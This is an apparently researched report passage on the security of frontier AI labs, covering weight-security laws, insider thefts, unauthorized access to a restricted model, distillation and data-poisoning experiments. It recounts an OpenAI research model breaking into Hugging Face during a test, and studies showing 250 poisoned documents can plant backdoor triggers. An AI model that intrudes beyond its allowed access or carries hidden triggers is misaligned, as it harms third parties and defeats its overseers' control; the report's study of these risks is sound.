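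Research on the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 produced harsher scores. According to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, the average score for securing model weights was 17%, the lowest of the five areas it lists. Eleven companies scored zero, and Anthropic scored highest, at 75%. The researchers scored only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may have had security measures it didn't disclose. The two ratings are compatible, because labs may have had decent commercial security in 2025 while giving outsiders almost no way to confirm it.

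### What the law requires

Until recently, a lab could drop a security promise at any time. Laws in Europe and the United States now restrict this, but none of them requires a lab to reach a specific RAND security level.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must define which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders not backed by a state, insiders and any others it expects. The code also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as encryption and access controls.

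OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy this code, and its list of controls closely follows the code's headings. The framework is only a public summary, so OpenAI may have named its expected attackers in the fuller version for regulators.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, works mainly through disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework describing how it uses cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Each company decides how strong those practices are, but the law forbids materially false statements about whether it follows its framework. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe what a lab publishes, though the lab also has a legal reason to keep it vague.

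SB 53 also requires labs to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a lab that discovered a theft by a foreign intelligence service might not have to report it under that provision. The European code, however, treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of learning about it.

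New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like California's law, the act relies on companies to write their own frameworks.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. The audits may reveal little about weight security if auditors only compare a lab's conduct with its own framework, because a lab that never promised to stop foreign spies could pass without being able to stop them.

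## Known thefts and intrusions at AI companies and their suppliers

Only breaches show who has got past AI labs' defenses, since labs list in their policies just the attackers they hope to stop. The evidence for the public cases varies a lot in quality. Courts have tested a few, companies have confirmed others, and some depend on what unnamed people told reporters.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that makes AI chips run efficiently, a job that gave him access to much of what he later took. In the original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over almost a year, starting in May 2022. The trial evidence showed a total of more than two thousand pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer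 Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data quickly inside it. Prosecutors did not mention model weights in the charges. A company couldn't run chip designs as it could a stolen model, but if it understood them, it could build better machines for training its own models.

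Google had many of the controls that security standards recommend. Prosecutors listed guards, badge readers, two-factor login, software that logged certain outgoing transfers, and automated checks for employees who seemed to be in two places at once. Google also limited network access for staff who traveled to China. Ding nevertheless spent five months there from October 2022, and while there helped raise money for a startup that had offered to make him its chief technology officer. While Ding was away on a later trip, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he seemed to be at work.

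By May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of its documents cited experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In early December 2023, Google noticed a new upload by Ding and questioned him within a week. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the 500 earlier files, and the trial evidence indicates that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer later that month. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, as The Wire China reported, and searched his past activity. The evidence had been in Google's logs since the first upload 19 months earlier, but nobody had looked for it.

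In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out the espionage counts, but he upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

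On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He was appealing his conviction as of October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

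Prosecutors had some evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state. He had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai and written that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities. But The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that his established ties were to private companies. The Chinese government might still have benefited, since it can ask domestic companies for technology, but that possibility doesn't prove what Ding intended.

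In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The five were Zhisuan and four companies and funds connected to MiraclePlus, a startup investor that had backed Zhisuan. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets, whether or not a government was involved. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of espionage, two months after the judge had overturned that part of the verdict.

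Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding, but it is bad news for the labs, because a thief with little planning took thousands of pages from a company with a large security staff and gained three more weeks by signing a promise. Google learned of the theft because he pitched the technology to investors at a conference in Beijing, which a trained spy probably would not have done.

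### Later insider cases

Other trade secret cases have mostly been disputes between American competitors. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain xAI's trade secrets. In February 2026, the judge dismissed the complaint because it did not describe any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI revise it and file again.

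The same month, the Justice Department charged three engineers with taking trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, and alleged that some of the files went to Iran. This is closer to the kind of case that worries governments, but the files mainly concerned phone processor security. Neither these files nor the xAI files are known to have included a frontier model's weights.

Lawsuits are probably a poor sample of insider thefts. A company that sues has to admit to customers and investors that it lost something and describe its secrets to a court, so a company may prefer to settle quietly with an employee who returns the files.

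### Intruders from outside

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing people familiar with the incident. According to its report, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

OpenAI's executives told their staff about the theft in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right about the hacker, but the FBI could have compared the intrusion with foreign operations unknown to OpenAI. The public learned of the theft more than a year later because somebody told a reporter.

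The best-established case of unauthorized access to a restricted model occurred in April 2026. Anthropic had given a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too capable at hacking for general release. Members of a private online forum began using the model the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's account of a Bloomberg report published two weeks later. The members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

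One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group also guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training data supplier. Neither the member's job nor the stolen information would have been enough to steal the weights, but together they gave the group access to a model that Anthropic was trying hard to restrict.

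Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Its August risk report appears to describe the same episode, disclosing that contractors had used Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks. Forum members could query the model but didn't have a copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off their access.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the breach might have exposed several of Anthropic's other models. A security expert told Fortune that if a random forum had gained access, "it's already been breached by China". Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* repeated the remark. The suspicion is reasonable because an intelligence service has more resources than a group of hobbyists, but the expert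 offered no public evidence for it.

The National Security Agency was also using Mythos that month, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Nothing suggests that the forum saw the agency's questions, but a foreign spy with the forum's access could have studied the abilities and weaknesses of a tool the NSA relied on without breaking into a classified network.

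AI companies have also exposed secrets by accident. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of users' chats and secret keys open to the internet. In March 2026, a faulty setting at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone and revealed that an unreleased model existed (The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*). According to Value the Markets, Anthropic also released source code by mistake, and OpenAI briefly exposed unreleased models. None of these accidents is known to have exposed a model's weights, but they suggest that a spy could learn a good deal by watching for errors.

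### Data contractors, software packages and model repositories

Labs pay outside companies to find people who write and grade training examples. These companies may never handle a model's weights, but the instructions they receive reveal which skills a lab is working on and what it considers a good answer. One company often works for several competing labs, so a thief who breaks into its systems can learn about all of them.

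Mercor, the source of the information that the Mythos group used, is the most important example. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach and traced it to LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets software connect to many AI models. Attackers had added malicious code to the package in March, and the altered versions were available for only a few hours. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to Wired.

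An attack on a free software package led to a theft from a data contractor, and the stolen information later helped outsiders reach a restricted model at Anthropic. Even excellent security on Anthropic's own machines might not have prevented the attack or the theft.

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, another data contractor, had left thousands of pages of project documents in files that anyone with the link could open. The documents included confidential material about its work for Google, Meta and xAI.

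A second attack on a software package reached OpenAI directly. In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in Axios, a JavaScript package. Google's security researchers attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea. An automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded the compromised version. Users' computers check the signature to confirm that a program comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the signing certificate could have passed off malware as an OpenAI product. OpenAI replaced the certificate and said it had found no evidence that anyone had taken user data or altered its software.

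This is one of the few cases in which a suspected state operation demonstrably got malicious code onto a frontier lab's systems. OpenAI may have been an accidental victim, since huge numbers of companies use the package and North Korean hackers often steal cryptocurrency, so the case doesn't show that North Korea was after AI. Whether OpenAI was the intended target would matter less if the attackers had found something valuable and sold it.

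Smaller suppliers can leak useful information too. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that hackers had broken into Mixpanel, a company that tracked how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The hackers got names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. A spy could use a list like this to choose people to trick, and RAND's experts thought even amateurs could carry out that kind of trick.

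The main danger on model repositories, the websites where developers share weights, is a tampered file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest repository, that contained code that could harm the computer loading them. An army that downloads an open model therefore has to check the file and the software around it as well as the model's answers. The repository itself can also be attacked, as when an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realized that its own test was responsible, according to KQED.

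### Distillation

Distillation could copy much of a model's ability using only the answers that the lab sells. Air-gapping the stored weights, limiting who can read them, and slowing the connection out of storage do not prevent this, because the lab has to keep copies of the model online to serve its customers.

American labs began publishing their complaints in earnest in February 2026. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its work and other labs' work (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)). Google described one campaign that sent its Gemini models more than 100,000 prompts. Anthropic gave the most detailed count, attributing about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for about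 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

In a White House memo in April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies offer models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can remove safeguards (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

In a much more detailed joint advisory published on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. They described distillation as the core of these companies' model development. The allegations against five of the companies are specific enough to compare.

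| Company | Period | Abilities it allegedly copied | Models it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering and mathematics | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering | M2 |
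| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent skills | Step 4 |

The sixth company, Z.AI, had allegedly taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The agencies also accused MiniMax of using Anthropic's coding tool to develop its own software and of trying to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account so far, but some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, and DeepSeek had already published R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's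 models and given the wrong dates.

The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a license that lets people build on it. Training on its answers would be hard to call theft. These problems are a reason not to treat every claim in the advisory as established fact, but they don't refute the broader allegation, which matches what three labs had reported.

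The agencies judge that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns. That knowledge would not mean the government ordered them, and the agencies did not allege that intelligence services ran them.

How much the Chinese companies gained is uncertain, and Just Security treats the question as open. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges. If they average 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 900 times as many. On those numbers, answers from Claude could not replace pretraining. But DeepSeek reported using only about 800,000 examples in one important stage of fine-tuning R1, and even 150,000 good answers would be a large addition to that set. Distillation could therefore save a company a great deal of work on reasoning and coding skills, though it would still have to pay for most of the computing.

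PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander". DeepSeek had given a more specific answer in 2025, in material published with a Nature paper about R1. Its researchers said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. Anyone who trains on the web would find such text hard to avoid. However, training on web pages can't explain millions of exchanges from fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic identified those accounts correctly.

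People disagree about whether distillation is theft. The labs have a strong complaint about access, since the companies used fake accounts and resellers to evade bans on use from China and on training competing models. The agencies also describe this as a violation of the labs' terms of use. But breaking a contract is different from stealing a file. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the answers they receive, and US copyright law generally doesn't protect text that no human wrote. A lab would also struggle to show that answers it sells to millions of people are a trade secret. Critics add that the labs trained their own models on other people's writing without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

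For national security, the abilities a copying company gains matter more than how the law classifies the copying. Just Security argues that the government has its own interest in keeping copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, regardless of the labs' private claims. That argument is strongest for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and weaker for abilities such as customer service.

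The agencies recommend that labs watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. This last measure would poison the distillers' training data, and could work well if labs identified the right accounts. But a wrongly suspected researcher or business would get worse answers without knowing why, which would be especially dangerous in medicine or engineering.

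State programs are much better protected against distillation than labs are. The public can't query a model on a classified network, so a foreign company can't distill what the model learned from secret files. But the commercial model it was built from is usually open to public queries, and a rival could copy many of the military model's general abilities from that version despite the Pentagon's security.

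### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

No court, government or company appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed language model's weights. The known leaks involved models that were smaller, older or less closely held. In October 2022, hackers broke into the image-generation company NovelAI, and its model weights appeared online. Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, someone posted a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the model was old.

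All three leaks became public because somebody posted the files, which a spy would have no reason to do. Companies' own detection has also been unreliable. Google found Ding's main theft only after a tip, and Anthropic learned about the misuse of Mythos Preview the same way. If a spy had copied a model in early 2026 and stayed hidden for as long as Ding did, the lab would not find out until well into 2027.

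The lack of public reports of thefts by states proves little. If each successful theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 35% chance that the public had heard of none after ten thefts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, and it could be lower for the best operations.

The distillation campaigns are some evidence that the Chinese companies behind them lacked the weights of the models they were querying. With the weights of Claude or GPT, they would have had less reason to run thousands of fake accounts to collect answers. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model for their own use to avoid revealing that they had it.

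The table sorts the main cases by what the thieves or users obtained. "Outputs" means a model's answers.

| Obtained | Case | Time before discovery | Link to a state | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | NovelAI, 2022 | Days at most | None alleged | Company statement and the posted files |
| Weights | Meta's Llama, 2023 | About a week after its release | None alleged | The posted files |
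| Weights | Mistral, 2024 | Days after the posting | None alleged | Chief executive's statement |
| Methods | Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | 19 months | Alleged, but the judge found the proof insufficient | Criminal conviction for theft |
| Methods | OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Not public | OpenAI believed there was none | Press report |
| Data | Mixpanel, 2025 | Less than three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure | None alleged | OpenAI's statement |
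| Data | Mercor, 2026 | Not public | None established | Company statement, with the amount claimed by the thieves |
| Outputs | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About two weeks | None established | Press report and Anthropic's later disclosure |
| Outputs | Distillation by six Chinese companies, since 2024 | Not public for most campaigns | "Likely" known to the Chinese government, according to US agencies | Statements by the agencies and labs |

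## Known breaches of government and classified systems

Defense-grade security has a mixed record in the defense world, though proposals to bring it to AI labs assume that it works there. Spies, leakers and hackers have beaten vetting, access limits and air gaps at least once each. The best-documented cases don't involve AI, but trials, official inquiries and declassified files show fairly clearly what went wrong in most of them.

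### Klaus Fuchs and vetting

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis, began passing British atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. Britain later sent him to help the Americans, and from August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before its first test.

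Vetting of Fuchs failed twice. Britain's security service, MI5, discounted a report from a Nazi German consulate that he was a communist. The Americans then accepted Britain's assurances about him without fully investigating him themselves. Los Alamos let scientists discuss their work across teams, but stricter limits might not have helped much, because Fuchs's own job covered some of what the Soviets most wanted to know.

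He escaped suspicion until 1949, when American codebreakers read old Soviet messages that pointed to him, and he confessed in January 1950. Washington broke off talks on restoring nuclear cooperation with Britain. In the early 1950s Britain introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators looked into the lives of people in sensitive jobs. Before that, they had mostly checked names against existing files.

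A lab that trusts a contractor to vet its own staff takes the same risk the Americans took when they trusted Britain to do so. Thorough vetting also carries a risk, because it produces files worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A lab that adopted the "Private SF-86" in the draft SL5 standard would hold a smaller collection of the same kind, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose whom to bribe or blackmail.

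### Edward Snowden and administrator access

Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2012 and 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later put the number at about 1.5 million. He worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, part of the time as a system administrator. Administrators keep computers running, so they can often open files they have no reason to read. Compartmentalization therefore gives little protection against them unless someone limits or monitors what they do.

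Monitoring also failed. A 2011 presidential order required agencies with classified networks to set up insider threat programs, but officials told reporters that the NSA site in Hawaii where Edward Snowden worked had not yet installed newer anti-leak software because its network connection was too slow. The NSA apparently didn't learn of the copying until Snowden had left the country.

The NSA then announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90%, mainly through automation. But in 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access and did not consistently lock its server racks. The same year, the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking secret material home for about 20 years. Agents seized some 50 terabytes of data from him, though it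 was unclear how much was classified.

This matters for AI labs because many have announced similar controls. Anthropic, for example, plans to require a second employee to approve access to weights. The NSA had a much stronger reason to follow through than most companies do, and it still had not finished three years later.

### The Shadow Brokers and stolen hacking tools

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting hacking tools that outside researchers attributed to the NSA. The agency has never publicly confirmed that the tools were its own. Stolen hacking tools are probably the closest precedent for stolen model weights, because both are digital files that a thief can use almost immediately.

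The group released its most damaging collection in April 2017. A month later, attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used one of the tools in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which the White House estimated did $10 billion of damage.

The public still doesn't know which protection failed. An insider may have taken the tools, a foreign service may have broken in, or an operator may have left copies on a machine outside the agency. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA has fixed the weakness. The publicly known changes were meant to limit the damage. Microsoft patched the main flaw a month before the release, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the White House later published its rules for deciding when agencies should disclose flaws they find. Patching wouldn't limit the damage from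 stolen model weights, because no patch can make them useless.

The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of some of these tools five months before the Shadow Brokers first posted anything. Symantec thought the group might have captured them from an American attack. If so, the NSA exposed the tools by using them, much as a lab exposes its model to distillation by selling access to it.

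In 2016, CIA employee Joshua Schulte copied the agency's hacking tools from an internal network. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had not monitored users' activity on the network. The unit had put building new tools ahead of protecting them, a common complaint about frontier AI labs as well. The reviewers thought that if the thief had secretly given the files to another country, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

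### Malicious code on classified military networks

In 2008, a state operation got malicious code past the separation between the US military's classified and unclassified networks, although RAND's experts thought an air gap would stop most such operations. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, revealed the breach two years later. He said a foreign intelligence service had put the code on a flash drive that someone plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. The code spread through both sets of networks. The Pentagon banned flash drives for more than a year and created US Cyber Command partly in response. The public record doesn't establish whether any secrets got out.

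People still have to bring software and data into isolated networks and make repairs. The draft SL5 standard relies on couriers to move large amounts of data between weight enclaves, so inspecting what they carry would be as important as having no network connection. Getting code in is also easier than getting a large file out, and a state that wanted to sabotage a military model might only need to get code in.

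### Recent intrusions at state bodies

In July 2025, hackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at many organizations. An Energy Department spokesman confirmed in Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) that the National Nuclear Security Administration was one of them. The attack probably did not reach classified systems. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person with knowledge of the breach, who reported no known loss of sensitive or classified information. The department described the effect on its systems as minimal.

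The department said the first effects occurred on July 18. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that, according to Microsoft, three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint flaws since at least July 7. As Salem describes it, Microsoft's statement was about the whole campaign and didn't establish which group had entered the nuclear agency, despite the headline. The company was still investigating other attackers. According to Vox's dates, OpenAI's o3 was still on a less protected network at Los Alamos that month, though no report suggests that the hackers got near it.

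Expert Insights' *US Nuclear Weapons Plant Breached By Foreign Hackers* (2025) reports that a foreign attacker used SharePoint flaws to breach a plant that Honeywell runs for the US government. The plant makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons.

If employees move classified information off an isolated network, hackers no longer need to cross an air gap to reach it. In September 2025, the Department of Energy told the contractor that runs its Nevada sites that it was opening an investigation. *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) concerns classified information processed on unapproved computers at a laboratory in Santa Barbara, California. The notice is not a finding of guilt.

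In November 2026, hackers broke into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a source who said the breach did not affect classified systems. The agencies used the network to gather intelligence from public sources, according to *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026). An intruder would learn few secrets from this material, but one who could edit it might mislead any analyst or AI model that relied on it. There is no public evidence that these intruders did so.

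The NSA's classified internal network had failed a week earlier, apparently not because of an attack. Officials linked the outage to efforts to patch PHP, a common programming language. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reports that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening and staggered their return, while a source insisted that classified work continued. The patching seems to have reduced the network's availability, though patching slowly leaves known flaws open.

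### The alleged theft from a Chinese supercomputing center

The largest alleged theft of this kind is from China. In spring 2026, a hacker or group using the name FlamingChina offered to sell more than 10 petabytes of data. Experts believed the data came from the state-run National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* reports that the data allegedly included secret defense documents and missile designs.

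Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* describes the theft as unverified. People who examined samples found some of them broadly consistent with such a center, according to VPN Central's *Hackers claim to have stolen 10 petabytes of data* (2026), but neither the center nor the Chinese government had confirmed anything by April 9. Real samples would show that the hacker had obtained some data, but they would not confirm the 10-petabyte total, which a seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

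Copying the claimed ten petabytes out over a network would take about 93 days at a constant 10 gigabits a second. If the claim is true and the data left that way, the center failed to stop the outbound traffic for about three months.

None of these accounts mentions model weights. The case is relevant to state AI programs because governments often put many users on one expensive machine, and a single breach could expose every user.

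### Mythos and the classified networks

Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

Warner was relaying what someone else had told him. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade group and three research organizations, so Rudd was not there to confirm or explain the remark. Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, which gave him a reason to pick a striking example.

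An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had identified some flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

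The test was a red-team exercise, in which an organization attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that nobody has claimed an outside intrusion. Social media users nevertheless presented Warner's remark as confirmation that the NSA had been breached. Shashank Joshi, the Economist journalist whose article had spread the remark, said it would be a mistake to read it literally. He thought the result surely depended on "using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

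Other experts also thought people were exaggerating the threat. Those in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) still advised organizations to isolate their systems better and improve intruder detection now, while planning longer-term upgrades. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) took a similar view of the model's effect on hacking in general, though it came out three weeks before Warner spoke.

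More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government asking it to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, arguing that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If other models are nearly as good, restricting Mythos won't keep this ability away from foreign intelligence services that target classified networks.

The public accounts leave unclear where the test began. If the testers ran Mythos from inside the networks, the result is evidence of what an intruder could do after crossing the air gap, but not of how hard the gap is to cross. That would still be worrying, because agencies now install AI models on these networks themselves, and a model with a backdoor could start on the inside.

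### What the public record leaves out

These cases illustrate how defense security fails, but they can't be used to estimate what share of attacks succeed, because agencies rarely announce the attacks they stop. Doing so would tell attackers what the agencies can detect. If one agency faced 10 serious attacks and stopped five, while another faced 1,000 and stopped 995, each would have five breaches. If all ten breaches became public, the two agencies would look equally bad, although the first stopped only half of its attacks and the second stopped 99.5%.

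The public record probably overrepresents leakers relative to spies, because it omits undetected thefts. Snowden, the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks all wanted an audience, so their cases were bound to become public. Spies try to stay hidden, and Fuchs was exposed only because codebreakers happened to read the right messages years later.

Governments have been targets for much longer than AI labs, and inspectors general, trials and declassification force some of their failures into the open. Labs face much less forced disclosure, so governments' longer list of known failures doesn't mean they are less secure. Even for governments, disclosure can be very slow. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer, another Soviet spy at wartime Los Alamos, until 2019.

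## Experiments on tampered data, leaked training data and protected chips

Victims of real breaches often can't tell what the attacker did. In an experiment, researchers plant the flaw themselves, so they can measure how often it works and how often a defense detects it. But they usually test much smaller models than agencies run, and simpler attacks than a spy would choose.

### How little poisoned data it takes

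*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, poisoning would get harder as training sets grow. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran what was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining.

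The team pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Larger models received more clean data, as they would in practice, up to 260 billion tokens. The team trained every combination three times to allow for chance.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 tokens of the largest models' training data.

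The planted behavior was very narrow, in that the model wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. Anthropic calls the behavior low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Earlier studies had found it harder to plant a backdoor that bypasses safeguards. Gibberish would still be a serious problem for an army whose officers relied on the model in a crisis.

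Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviors in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that it switched from English to German on cue. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

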